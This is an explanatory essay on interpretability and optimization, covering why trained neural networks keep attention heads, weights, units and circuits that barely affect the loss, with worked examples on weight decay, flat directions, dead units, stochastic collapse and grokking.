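# Why training builds and keeps internal structures that do not improve the loss

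## What it means for a structure not to improve the loss

A neural network is a large mathematical function whose output depends on adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets the weights through a long series of small corrections that reduce the loss, a single score for how badly the network does on its training data. Yet researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks, often find parts that don't seem to help reduce the loss. When they delete one of these parts and measure the loss again, it changes little or not at all. Researchers don't yet know why training builds and keeps such parts, or whether the parts are really as unhelpful as they seem.

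Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, removed attention heads from language models. Attention heads are the components that carry information from earlier words of a text to later ones, and many of them put most of their attention on the marker that opens every text, which has no meaning of its own. In Gemma-3-4B, a Google model with about four billion weights and 272 heads, they ranked the heads by how strongly they did this and silenced the top of the ranking, at a pruning ratio of 12.5%, by setting their output weights to zero. Without retraining, average accuracy on eight question-answering benchmarks went from 64.8% to 64.1%. When they pruned at the same ratio but chose components by the size of their weights, accuracy fell to 54.3%.

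Other models give similar results. In *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models from three families. On average, they could switch off more than 12% of the heads and keep accuracy on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, within 1% of the original. The heads they switched off varied with the input, so the result does not identify heads that could be removed permanently. In *Structural Sensitivity in Compressed Transformers*, Basu, Basu and Deb (2026) found that 21 of the 32 layers in LLaMA-2-7B could each be removed alone with an increase of less than 0.5 in perplexity, a measure of prediction error.

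### Loss, training and the parts of a network

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is its average surprise at the token that actually comes next. The surprise at a token with probability p is −ln p, measured in nats, so it is 0.69 nats for a probability of one half and 4.6 nats for one in a hundred. Strictly, the loss refers to the training data, but experimenters mostly estimate it on other text.

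Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. In the Gemma experiment, perplexity on a set of Wikipedia articles rose from 10.21 to 11.27, a small but nonzero increase in loss of about 0.10 nats from a starting value of about 2.3. Removing part of a model can also raise the loss a lot while lowering accuracy only a little. The difference between the two effects was much larger on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B at a pruning ratio of 25%. Average accuracy fell from 67.3% to 63.1%, while perplexity rose from 7.71 to 20.55, an increase in loss of nearly one nat.

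Training lowers the loss by gradient descent. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, write the basic rule as

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η∇L(θ(t)).

Here θ stands for all the weights together and L for the loss. The gradient ∇L gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise as that weight increases, and the learning rate η sets the size of the step. The weights start out random. Many training runs also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step regardless of the data. When developers add a term to the loss, such as a penalty on large weights, the sum is called the penalized objective. Checkpoints are copies of the network that developers save during training.

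Modern language models are transformers, stacks of layers in which attention heads move information between positions and other components process each position separately. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes all of these components as reading from and adding to a shared running list of numbers, the residual stream. A network's activations are the numbers it computes on the way to its output. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, usually as a direction in its activations; "this text is in French" might be one. A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation, such as the pair of attention heads that lets a model continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. "Structure" here covers features, circuits, single components and the connections between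 them.

Researchers mostly use probes and ablation to find out what a structure is for. A probe is a simple predictor trained to read a property out of the activations. If it succeeds, the information is present, but the network may not use it. Ablation tests this more directly, by removing or overwriting a component and looking for a change in the output. The overwriting value may be zero, the component's average over many texts, or its value on an unrelated text, and the choice can affect the result.

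### An argument that useless structures should not exist

The expectation that a trained network holds nothing idle rests on a short argument.

1. Training changes a network only in ways that lower the loss.
2. So a structure arises only if it lowers the loss.
3. Training removes a structure that stops lowering the loss.
4. A structure that lowers the loss shows a benefit when someone measures it.

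If all four premises held, every structure in a trained network would improve the loss, and removing any head or layer would raise it. If a component can be removed without raising the loss, at least one premise is false for that component. Each premise has some plausibility, however.

The update rule almost directly implies that training never raises the loss. For a small enough step, the loss changes by about −η‖∇L‖², where η is the learning rate and ‖∇L‖ is the length of the gradient. A square is never negative, so the loss falls or stays the same.

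*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) cites a growing number of transformers that represent much more than what helps them predict the next token. Since training rewards that prediction, one could reasonably expect a model's activations at each position to hold only what helps with it, and earlier researchers found just this on some synthetic tasks. More generally, any structure that arises would seem to do so by lowering the loss, because random weights contain almost no working circuits, a circuit needs many weights to line up, and the loss looks like the only thing that could line them up.

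One might expect training to remove a structure that does not improve the loss, because weight decay keeps shrinking a structure that nothing renews, and the model could use the space for something else. Interpretability researchers also rely on this reasoning. For example, *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024), a paper on how best to overwrite a component, remarks that a model is unlikely to hold many "dormant" mechanisms fit for a complex task, because such redundancy wastes computation.

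It seems true by definition that if a structure lowers the loss, the loss measured without it must be higher. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, traces this reasoning to the counterfactual theory of causation, which goes back to David Hume and which the philosopher David Lewis formalized. The theory holds, roughly, that an event depends on a cause if it would not have happened without that cause. Mueller argues that most causal experiments on networks take this theory for granted, along with its known failures.

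The argument also conflates why training built a structure with why the structure is still there, and the two can have different answers. A circuit may have lowered the loss early in training, become useless once training produced something better, and survived because nothing shrank it. Or a connection may have appeared as a by-product and become useful later. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) complain in *Position*, a paper calling for a science of training, that most work on model internals is about what computations a model performs and seldom about why those computations developed. Ablating parts of the finished network can show only what they do now, which is why Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher, warned in Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025) against inferring a structure's importance from the end of training alone.

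### Four meanings of "no benefit"

A researcher who calls a structure useless may mean any of four things, and evidence for one is often mistaken for evidence for another.

Most often, it means that removing the structure does not increase the loss. Let c(S) be the loss of the network with structure S ablated, minus the loss of the intact network; S does not improve the loss in this sense if c(S) is zero or negative. Ablation leaves the rest of the network unchanged, so the claim applies only to this set of weights and to the text used to measure the loss. The pruning results above all use this definition, though some measure accuracy instead of loss.

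A different claim is that a network retrained without the structure performs as well as one that has it. To test this, experimenters train a new network under conditions that keep the structure from forming, then compare its performance with the original's. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, tested class-selective neurons in image classifiers, which respond strongly to one category of picture and weakly to the rest. They added a penalty on selectivity to the training objective. Test accuracy rose by more than 2% for ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet. For ResNet20 on CIFAR10, they could reduce selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without affecting accuracy, and reducing it almost to zero lowered accuracy by about 2%. So a network can largely do without class-selective neurons if it is trained without them. The experiment doesn't show what would happen if they were removed from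 a network that had been trained with them.

In a narrower sense that applies to language models, the structure does not help predict the next token. Rofin and colleagues define a feature of the text so far as useless for the next token if some optimal predictor of that token does not compute the feature. Their main example is a transformer that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. The colour of the piece on some square may not affect which moves are legal now, but may matter three moves later. Training adds up the loss over all positions, so such a feature can lower the loss without helping the next prediction. The definition requires only that some optimal predictor can do without the feature. A particular network might still use it to predict the next token, and ablating it would then make that prediction worse.

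Finally, the loss gradient may give the structure no support. Suppose a number s, a function of the weights, measures how strong the structure is. Gradient descent on the loss changes s at a rate proportional to −∇L·∇s, the overlap between the direction in which training moves the weights and the direction that would strengthen the structure. If this is zero or negative, training on the loss is not strengthening the structure at that moment. But where the loss is flat in every direction, the gradient is zero, so even a circuit that the network depends on gets no support. Whether a structure has support therefore helps explain why it grows or stays, but a lack of support late in training is poor evidence that the structure is useless.

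A toy example shows how the four differ. Suppose a later stage of a network adds the signals from two components, A and B, and caps the sum at one, so that y = min(1, A + B). Let the loss be 2.30 − 0.30y nats, with A = B = 1 in the finished network.

Delete A and y is still 1, so the loss stays at 2.00. The same goes for B. Delete both and the loss jumps to 2.30. By the removal test each component is useless, and the pair is worth 0.30 nats. Retraining agrees about the single component, since a network with only A can reach 2.00, and agrees about the pair. The gradient test gives another answer: with A + B at 2, a small change in either component leaves y at its ceiling, so the gradient supports neither, although together they matter. And the signal itself, as opposed to the components that carry it, is useful for predicting the next token throughout. (Training by small steps from near zero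 would have stopped as soon as A + B reached 1, where deleting either component hurts. The spare strength would need an explanation of its own.)

Philosophers call the situation overdetermination, more than one cause each sufficient for the same effect, and Mueller's complaint is that ablating one component at a time systematically misses such causes. Real networks are full of milder versions. Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove*, measured about 53,000 pruned versions of four language models, covering every combination of layer groups up to a limit. For two groups i and j they computed the interaction

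c({i, j}) − c({i}) − c({j}),

which in the toy example is 0.30 − 0 − 0. Apart from a few critical groups whose removal alone wrecks the model, the interaction was positive and faded with distance: taking out two nearby groups cost more than the sum of taking out each. The consequences for anyone adding up single ablations are severe. On a Gemma model, removing the four groups that looked cheapest one at a time gave a perplexity 581% above that of the best choice of four.

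A backup component sometimes has no visible effect until the primary one fails. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) describes a way to find these backups by comparing the effect of ablating a component in the intact network with the effect of ablating it after the primary components are removed. The effect grows if the component is a backup and stays small if it is irrelevant. Later components can also adjust their output when an earlier one is removed, which preserves part of the behaviour. The ablation then understates what the earlier component did, as *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) notes.

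Removing a structure from a trained network can also overstate how much it improves the loss. Tian (2026), in *Beyond receptive fields*, measured the contribution of blocks that let a convolutional network use a wider stretch of a long sequence, such as a genome, when labeling each position. On simulated genomes, removing the blocks from a trained network gave an estimate 8.3 times as large as training a network without them did. On real genomes, the estimate was 16.1 times as large. The blocks contained normalization layers, which rescale activations using averages over the whole sequence and so pass along a summary of it. Removing the blocks therefore also removed part of the path the trained network relied on for that summary. A network trained without the blocks did the task nearly as well because it got the summary through its remaining normalization layers.

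### Small benefits and zero benefits

An experiment can show that a structure's benefit is too small to detect, but not that it is zero. Su and colleagues scored their pruned models on five tasks with 1,000 questions each and estimated the standard error of the average score, the typical size of chance fluctuation, at about 0.7 percentage points. A head that adds 0.2 points would be hard to distinguish from chance. Scoring the intact and ablated models on the same questions lowers the detection threshold, because much of the chance variation is then shared, but it does not remove the threshold. A benefit confined to rare inputs is even harder to detect. Training has no such threshold, because even a very slight effect on the loss contributes to the gradient.

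The choice of test matters as much as its precision. In the same experiments, the layers with the smallest effect on perplexity for Wikipedia text were middle layers that the models need for MMLU. Without those layers, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B scored between 24% and 28% on the exam, about what guessing yields on four-option questions. With a quarter of their layers removed from the deep end instead, they scored 67.1% and 68.4%. Judged by Wikipedia perplexity alone, the middle layers would have seemed useless. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues cite a similar result from an earlier experiment on three heads of LLaMA-2-7B, in which silencing a head could leave the loss unchanged on text from Wikipedia but change it on text from the code-hosting site GitHub.

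### The candidate explanations

The proposed explanations for idle structure differ in which premise they give up.

Training can change a network in ways that do not lower the loss. Weight decay and similar penalties pull the weights towards something other than a low loss, and the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into steps, has biases of its own. Either may build structure that does not improve the loss.

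In three more explanations, a structure can arise without lowering the loss. A hitchhiking feature grows because the updates that strengthen something useful also strengthen it. In circuit sharing, the weights that compute a feature at positions in the text where it is useful also compute it at positions where it is useless. Interference weights are a side effect of superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions. The overlap creates irrelevant or harmful effective connections between features.

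According to other explanations, the structure may have formed because it lowered the loss, and training does not remove structures that have stopped helping. A neutral structure, which neither raises nor lowers the loss, can persist because removing it means moving along a flat direction, a change to the weights that leaves the loss the same and so produces no gradient. A vestigial structure remains after it has stopped lowering the loss. A scaffold is a structure that the network needed in order to learn but does not need once trained.

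In the remaining explanations, a structure can improve the loss even when a test shows no benefit. In pre-caching, the network computes something at one position that helps only at later positions, so a test of the immediate next token misses the benefit. A structure may also help only on rare inputs, or have a duplicate or backup that compensates when it is ablated. These structures seem useless only because of how they were tested. Different explanations can also apply to the same structure at different times. For example, a feature might first appear as a hitchhiker and then remain because it lies along a flat direction.

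## Why gradient descent leaves unused structure in place

Gradient descent does not directly remove a structure that stops lowering the loss, although the third premise of the argument is that training does remove it. Changing the strength of a neutral structure leaves the loss unchanged, so the gradient in that direction is zero.

A zero gradient can also mean that a useful structure has reached its best size. If something disturbs such a structure, the gradient becomes nonzero and restores it. The gradient stays zero along a flat direction however far the weights move, so gradient descent neither restores their old value nor drives them towards zero.

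### An example with two weights

Suppose a model has two weights and its output is their sum, which should equal 1. The loss is

L = ½(w1 + w2 − 1)².

The derivative of the loss with respect to each weight is w1 + w2 − 1, so each step changes both weights by the same amount. If training starts at (0.8, −0.4), the sum is 0.4 and the derivative is −0.6. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first step adds 0.06 to each weight and gives (0.86, −0.34). The steps get smaller as the sum approaches 1, and training ends at (1.1, −0.1). The difference between the weights stays at 1.2 throughout.

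The neutral structure is the difference between w1 and w2, not either weight by itself. Setting w2 to zero in the trained model raises the loss from 0 to 0.005, because w1 alone overshoots. An experimenter who ablated w2 would therefore find that it helps slightly, although a model trained with w1 alone would do equally well. Weights of 0.5 and 0.5 would also solve the task equally well, and training reached 1.1 and −0.1 only because of where it started.

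Now add weight decay of strength λ, which subtracts ηλw from each weight w at every step, where η is the learning rate. The loss gives the difference no support, so each step multiplies it by 1 − ηλ. After t steps it equals

1.2(1 − ηλ)^t ≈ 1.2e^(−ηλt).

The loss gradient counteracts weight decay on the sum w1 + w2, so the sum settles a little below 1, at 2/(2 + λ). With λ = 0.1, both weights end near 0.476 and the loss is about 0.001 instead of 0. Decay has removed the difference between the weights, which did not affect the loss, but w2 is still in use and now contributes as much to the sum as w1.

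Real networks have many flat directions of this kind because of how their parts fit together. The last layer of a classifier produces a score for each answer, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Raising every score by the same amount leaves the probabilities unchanged, so for each input to the last layer, the sum of the weights from that input to all the scores does not affect the loss. In *Neural Mechanics*, Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2020) proved that this sum stays constant under gradient descent with infinitely small steps, and that weight decay makes it shrink exponentially. They trained VGG-16, an image classifier, with several strengths of decay, and the measured sums followed the predicted curves almost exactly.

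### Starting weights that survive training

In linear regression, training can likewise leave a large part of the random starting weights unchanged. The model predicts a number as a weighted sum of N inputs and trains on P examples. Each example changes the weights by a multiple of that example's inputs. If P is less than N, training never moves the weights in at least N − P independent directions. With 100 weights and 50 examples, that is at least half of the directions.

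Gradient descent never changes the weights in directions where the training inputs do not vary. *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks* (Advani and Saxe, 2017) calls these directions the frozen subspace. In every other direction, the weights approach their final value as e^(−κt/τ), where κ measures how much the training inputs vary in that direction and τ sets the time scale. Learning takes a thousand times as long if κ is a thousand times smaller, so weights in directions with very small κ are nearly frozen.

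The frozen weights don't affect the training loss, but they can make predictions on new examples less accurate, because the new inputs may vary in the frozen directions. In Advani and Saxe's model, they add (1 − P/N)σ₀² to the expected squared error on new examples, where σ₀ is the typical size of a starting weight. *Minnorm training* (2018) describes an algorithm that minimizes the size of the weights as well as the error. The paper reports that, in a similar linear setting, this algorithm cleared the frozen directions and eventually performed as well as a model whose frozen weights the experimenters had removed by hand. Weight decay also clears the frozen directions. For networks with several linear layers, *Solving Inverse Problems with Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2025) proves that weight decay shrinks the part of the first layer outside the span of the data by a fixed factor at each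 step, and that nothing else changes that part.

Exactly flat directions are easy to count in small problems. *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace* (2018) gives a two-class example that reduces to two training points with d inputs each. Of its 2d weight directions, 2d − 2 are flat. Adding a little noise to the examples gives most of these directions a slight curvature, so training moves the weights along them very slowly instead of not at all. Large language models probably have few directions that are exactly flat for lack of data, since developers commonly train them on 20 or more tokens per weight.

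Traces of the starting weights survive training in transformers. An untrained transformer already favours some outputs over others, and the random seed that set its weights determines which ones. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) describes a test that feeds sequences of random vectors to a model and records which dimensions of its final activations respond most. The pattern identifies the seed at any later point in training, so the paper proposes using it as a fingerprint to trace where a model came from. However, training may have built useful structure on top of these initial biases, in which case removing them would increase the loss.

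### How fast weight decay works

Developers train most language models with AdamW, an optimizer that scales each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Straight to Zero*, write its update as

θ(t) = (1 − ηλ)θ(t−1) − η·m/(√v + ε),

where m and v are running averages of the gradient and of its square, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. They give 0.1 as the typical value of λ in language-model training. When a weight's gradient is always zero, only the first term remains. With a learning rate of 0.0003, the weight loses 0.003% of its size per step. Its half-life is ln 2/0.00003, or about 23,000 steps, and after 100,000 steps 5% of it is left.

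Most training runs lower the learning rate over time, which also slows weight decay in the usual form of AdamW. The fraction of an unsupported weight that remains is roughly e^(−λS), where λ is the weight decay coefficient and S is the sum of the learning rates over the steps since the weight lost support. The table applies this formula to a run of 100,000 steps with a peak learning rate of 0.0003 and λ = 0.1, leaving out the short warm-up.

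| Learning rate | Left if unsupported for the whole run | Left if unsupported for the second half | Left if unsupported for the last tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 5% | 22% | 74% |
| Falls linearly to 10% of peak | 19% | 61% | 96% |
| Falls linearly to zero | 22% | 69% | 99% |

A structure that becomes useless late in training therefore survives almost whole under the schedule that Bergsma and colleagues found best for the loss.

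Longer training doesn't necessarily remove more unused structure. One rule of thumb, which *Power Lines* (Bergsma et al., 2025) takes from earlier work by Wang and Aitchison, is to divide the weight decay λ by K when the dataset grows K times. This keeps the product of decay and number of steps the same, so the same fraction of unused structure survives. The rule is based on AdamW's weights being a moving average of past updates, over a window of about 1/(ηλ) steps, where η is the learning rate. According to *Power Lines*, the best window, measured in passes through the data, stayed stable on image tasks as models and datasets grew.

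Reported decay values can also mislead because implementations differ. The standard version in PyTorch, a widely used programming library, multiplies the decay setting by the learning rate, as in the formula above. "Independent" weight decay omits that multiplication. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) states that at a peak learning rate of 0.0003, a PyTorch setting of 0.1 corresponds to an independent setting of 0.00003.

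The half-life applies only if the gradient is exactly zero. Because AdamW divides by the recent size of the gradient, even a tiny random gradient produces steps of nearly normal size. *Rotational Equilibrium* (Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi, 2023) analyses a simplified case in which the gradient is pure noise. Random steps enlarge the weights and decay shrinks them, and the two effects balance when the typical weight size is √(η/2λ), or about 0.039 with the settings above. A weight with no useful role can therefore lose all trace of its starting value without decaying to zero.

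### What weight decay misses

Developers often exempt some parameters from weight decay. Kosson and colleagues describe decaying weight vectors but not biases as common and good practice. Biases are the constants that a network adds to its weighted sums. If an unused bias is exempt from decay and its gradient is zero, it keeps its value for the rest of training.

Normalization layers also limit the effect of weight decay. They rescale activations to a standard size, so multiplying all the weights that feed into a normalization layer by the same positive number doesn't change its output. If the normalization applies to each neuron separately, decay can shrink an unused neuron's incoming weights for a long time without weakening its normalized output, and can reduce the neuron's effect only by shrinking its outgoing weights. If the normalization applies to a whole layer, decay can still shrink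 an unsupported part of the layer relative to the rest.

In the parts of the network that are in use, weight decay mainly controls how fast the weights change direction. The gradient grows as the weights shrink, so smaller weights change direction faster. Decay and the gradient updates eventually balance, so that the weights keep a stable size and rotate by a steady angle per step. *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* (2026) tested how much of decay's effect on the loss comes from this change in speed. It compared two training runs of a Llama model with 124 million weights. The first used a decay of 0.1, and the second used no decay but adjusted the learning rate to match the first run's effective speed. The loss curves stayed close together, so clearing any unused weights through decay in the first run made little difference to the loss.

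### Tokens that almost never appear in training

Developers often build the vocabulary of a tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, from different text than they use to train the language model. As a result, some tokens almost never occur in training. The model has an input vector for each token, a list of weights that it uses only when that token occurs. If a token never occurs, its vector's gradient is zero throughout training, so these vectors provide a natural experiment on unused weights.

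*Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) found such tokens in every one of a wide range of open models, typically making up 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary. The input vectors of unseen tokens were near zero in OLMo v1.7, which applies weight decay to all input vectors. They were not near zero in the first version of OLMo, which uses no decay, or in Pythia and GPT-NeoX, where decay affects only the weights that the model uses in the current step. These models differ in other ways too, but the results are what one would expect if only weight decay clears unused vectors.

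The same tokens also have output vectors, which the model uses to score each token as a possible next one. In many models these are separate from the input vectors, and they receive a gradient even for unseen tokens, because every training step lowers the scores of tokens that did not come next. An unseen token's output vector therefore helps lower the loss by keeping that token improbable, while its input vector does nothing. Some models use a single vector for both purposes, so their unseen tokens have no unused vector.

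Under-trained tokens can cause errors when someone uses them. OpenAI's models before GPT-4o mishandled many of them, sometimes making up a different word or repeating themselves. The problem has continued in code models. *From Where Words Come* (2026) traces 44% of the under-trained tokens in StarCoder2 3B to variable names and fragments of them, and suggests that the tokenizer overfitted to a few large code repositories.

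### Units that fall silent

Many networks use rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which output a weighted sum of their inputs if it is positive and zero otherwise. If the sum is negative for every training example, the unit always outputs zero, and researchers call it dead. Small changes to its incoming weights don't affect the rest of the network, so the gradient for those weights is zero. *Non-convergence to the optimal risk for Adam and stochastic gradient descent optimization* (2025) proves that if every unit in a layer is dead, the gradient is exactly zero for every weight in that layer and in all the layers before it.

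A network can perform well even when most of the units in a layer are dead. In *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder*, Norton (2026) studied programs that learn to play Atari games. Their first layers had random weights that never changed, and the next layer had 64 trainable ReLUs. One program in his earlier work finished at +18.8 in Pong, where the best possible score is +21, with only three of the 64 units alive.

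The units died because the layer's inputs were large but varied little from one screen to the next, since a Pong screen is mostly a bright background that never changes. A unit with random weights therefore tended to be on for every screen or off for every screen, and those that were off had no gradient to turn them on. In new runs, between 3 and 6 units were alive at the end of training. When Norton subtracted the average screen from every input, between 59 and 63 stayed alive. The number of live units in the original programs was thus weak evidence of how many units the game required.

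Inactive units also build up in ordinary networks whose layers all train. Jin and Li (2026), in *The Growth Path Is the Missing Half of Neural Networks*, trained networks with three layers of 300 units on a long series of image-classification tasks. Late in training, 30%, 94% and 92% of the units in the three layers were inactive with Adam (AdamW without built-in weight decay), compared with 9%, 60% and 35% with plain stochastic gradient descent.

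Jin and Li's experiments also show that gradient descent does not always reclaim idle space in a network, even when the network could make better use of it. They added a rule that removes units the rest of the network uses little and makes new ones from units it uses heavily. With Adam, accuracy on common tasks rose by 1.16 percentage points while the network needed only 60% of the computation. Replacing the same number of units at random gave no gain.

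Weight decay sometimes revives a dead unit. As the incoming weights shrink, the unit's sum approaches its bias. If the bias is positive and exempt from decay, the sum eventually becomes positive for some input and the gradient returns. If the bias is negative, the unit stays off. Changes in earlier layers can also revive a unit by changing its inputs, but this could not happen in Norton's programs because their earlier layers never changed.

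### Gradient noise can remove structure

Training usually estimates the gradient at each step from a small random batch of examples, and the resulting noise can push networks towards simpler forms. *Stochastic Collapse* (Chen, Kunin et al., 2023) identifies two arrangements of weights that gradient descent can't leave. In one, all the weights into and out of a neuron are zero, and with most common activation functions, every batch gives those weights a zero gradient. In the other, two neurons in the same layer have identical incoming and outgoing weights, so every batch changes both in the same way and they stay identical. In both cases, a smaller network could compute the same function.

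Noise can draw the weights towards these arrangements because it gets weaker as the weights get closer, so it acts like repeated multiplication by random numbers. Suppose each step multiplies a weight by 1.5 or 0.5 with equal probability. The average over many runs stays the same, but one step of each kind leaves 0.75 of the original weight, so in almost every run the weight shrinks towards zero.

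For a single weight θ near zero, Chen and colleagues describe the process with the equation

dθ = μθ dt + ζθ dB,

where μ is the rate at which the loss gradient makes the weight grow, ζ is the strength of the noise and dB is a random increment. The logarithm of θ drifts at a rate of μ − ζ²/2, so the weight collapses to zero whenever μ is less than ζ²/2. That includes cases where μ is positive and a larger weight would lower the loss. Noise can therefore remove a structure that is slightly useful, as well as one that is useless.

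Chen and colleagues looked for collapse in two image classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-18. After long training, many layers contained large groups of neurons with nearly identical weights, and higher learning rates generally left fewer distinct neurons. The effect of batch size was less clear, although in the theory the strength of the noise depends on it. Collapse also continued after the training loss and test accuracy had levelled off at around 10,000 steps. The longer the networks then trained at a high learning rate, the fewer distinct neurons they had, and the better they did on new images once the rate was lowered.

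When this kind of collapse makes two neurons identical, both remain in the network as duplicates. The theory is weaker for neurons with many weights. Ramachandran and Sra (2026), in *Percolation Dynamics in Optimization*, calculated that if the noise is equally strong in every direction leading away from one of these arrangements, noise alone can trap the weights there only when there is one such direction. With more directions, the loss gradient or weight decay has to help. Ramachandran and Sra also extended the theory to AdamW under certain conditions and observed that its weight decay helps neurons merge.

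In the two-weight example, noise has no effect on the difference between the weights, because both would receive the same gradient even if the target varied from batch to batch. Kunin and colleagues show that this is true of every flat direction that comes from a symmetry of the network, since the loss on each batch has the same symmetry as the loss on the full dataset. Collapse can occur only if individual batches push the structure up and down, even if the pushes nearly cancel on average.

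The third premise is therefore false for plain gradient descent and only partly true for training as developers practise it. Neutral structure lasts if its parameters are exempt from decay, if normalization cancels the shrinkage, or if training ends before decay can remove it. It disappears if decay acts on it for several multiples of 1/(ηλ) steps, or if batch noise drives it to zero. Structure that does even slight harm disappears faster. Suppose a structure of size s adds ½hs² to the loss. Plain gradient descent with decay then multiplies s by about 1 − η(h + λ) at each step, so if h and λ are both 0.1, the structure shrinks twice as fast as under decay alone. At s = 0.1 it adds only 0.0005 nats to the loss, which an ablation experiment could easily miss.

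## Structure built by regularization and the optimizer

Weight decay can build structure as well as remove it. The first premise, that training changes a network only in ways that lower the loss, holds for plain gradient descent with small steps. But the penalties and optimizers developers use can also move the weights in ways that leave the loss unchanged or raise it slightly.

### Penalties and implicit regularization

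With the usual penalty on large weights, the penalized objective is

L(θ) + (α/2)‖θ‖²,

where L is the loss, α sets the strength of the penalty, and ‖θ‖ is the weight norm, the square root of the sum of all the squared weights. A step can lower this objective while raising L, as long as the penalty falls by more.

In the earlier two-weight example, weight decay evened out the weights with almost no effect on the loss. *The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) shows that such a change can affect predictions on new inputs. In its example, a model predicts w1x1 + w2x2 and trains on a single case, in which both inputs are 1 and the target is 2. The weights quickly reach roughly (0, 2), and weight decay then moves them to about (1, 1). The training loss hardly changes, but the model has learned to add. For inputs 3 and 5, it predicts about 10 before the move and about 8 after it.

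Even without an explicit penalty, the training method can also favour one of several equally good solutions, which researchers call implicit regularization. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues, 2026) works out a simple case. Several units contribute to an output that should equal 1, and each unit's contribution is the product of its incoming and outgoing weights, which start out equal. Gradient descent with very small steps multiplies every contribution by the same factor, so two contributions that start at 0.01 and 0.04 end at 0.2 and 0.8. Rescaling the gradients so that both units get equally large updates instead makes every weight grow by the same amount, and the contributions end at about 0.43 and 0.57. Both models have zero loss and differ only because of the training rule.

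### Grokking on modular addition

The best-studied case of a penalty shaping a circuit is grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but gets new examples right only much later. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113. Sums wrap around at 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37. The training set held 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. Each epoch, or pass through the training set, was a single step of AdamW. The weight decay was 1, ten times the typical value for language models.

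The finished network represents each number as an angle on a circle and adds the angles. It then scores each candidate answer c with a sum of terms of the form

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113),

where a and b are the numbers to add and k takes five values, the key frequencies. Every cosine equals 1 when c is the right answer. For wrong answers the cosines mostly cancel.

Nanda and colleagues tracked this circuit through training with two altered versions of the loss. They computed the restricted loss, which falls as the circuit improves, by keeping only the key frequencies in the network's output. They computed the excluded loss on the training data with those frequencies removed. This loss rises as the network comes to depend on the circuit instead of on memorized answers.

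Training went through three phases. During memorization, up to about epoch 1,400, the training loss fell, the test loss stayed high, and the network did not use the key frequencies. During circuit formation, from epoch 1,400 to 9,400, the excluded loss rose, the restricted loss began to fall, and the sum of squared weights fell, while the ordinary training and test losses stayed flat. During cleanup, from epoch 9,400 to 14,000, the weights shrank sharply, the network lost its memorized answers, and the test loss suddenly dropped.

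The circuit therefore formed mostly while the training loss was flat, and Nanda and colleagues think weight decay probably caused this. Their networks did not grok without weight decay or some other regularization. But a flat curve is weak evidence by itself, because improvements too small to see on a plot still affect the gradient.

The cleanup was also incomplete. When Nanda and colleagues deleted everything except the key frequencies from the final scores, the loss fell by 70%, from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 7.2 × 10⁻⁸, so the leftover components had been doing slight harm. The layer that turns the input numbers into vectors also contained a sixth frequency that later parts of the network hardly used. At this learning rate, weight decay halves a component that has no gradient about every 700 steps. The sixth frequency should therefore have vanished long before training ended at epoch 40,000, so gradient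 updates must have maintained it.

### Circuit efficiency

In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) proposed that weight decay favours the addition circuit because it is more efficient than the memorizing circuit. They call a circuit efficient if it produces large output scores from a small weight norm. Larger scores for the right answer lower the loss by making the network more confident, but larger weights raise the penalty. The penalized objective is therefore lowest when efficient circuits produce most of the output scores. The memorizing circuit appears first only because the network learns it faster.

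Suppose two circuits both give the right answers on the training data, but the memorizing circuit needs twice the weight norm of the efficient one to produce the same scores. If scores grow in proportion to the weights, the combined weight norm for a given total score is smallest when the efficient circuit contributes 80% of the score and the memorizing circuit 20%. If scores grow with the square of the weights or faster, as they do when a network scales up two or more layers together, the combined norm is smallest when the efficient circuit contributes the whole score. Varma and colleagues proved that both outcomes can occur in their simplified model.

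The theory also predicts that memorizing is more efficient than adding below some critical dataset size, because a memorizing circuit needs a larger weight norm with each extra example, while the addition circuit handles all pairs with the same norm. Varma and colleagues tested the claim about norms by training networks on random labels, which a network can only memorize. As the dataset grew, these networks needed a larger norm to produce the same scores, while networks that had learned to add did not.

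Varma and colleagues then tested a new prediction, that a network that has already grokked should go back to memorizing if it continues training on fewer examples than the critical size. They observed this effect, which they call ungrokking. Below a certain dataset size, test accuracy fell from 100% to nearly zero. The drop came at the same size regardless of weight decay strength, as the theory predicts, because changing the strength does not change which circuit is more efficient. Near the critical size, the theory allows networks to settle on a mixture of the two circuits, and at least 6 of 200 runs leveled off at an intermediate test accuracy.

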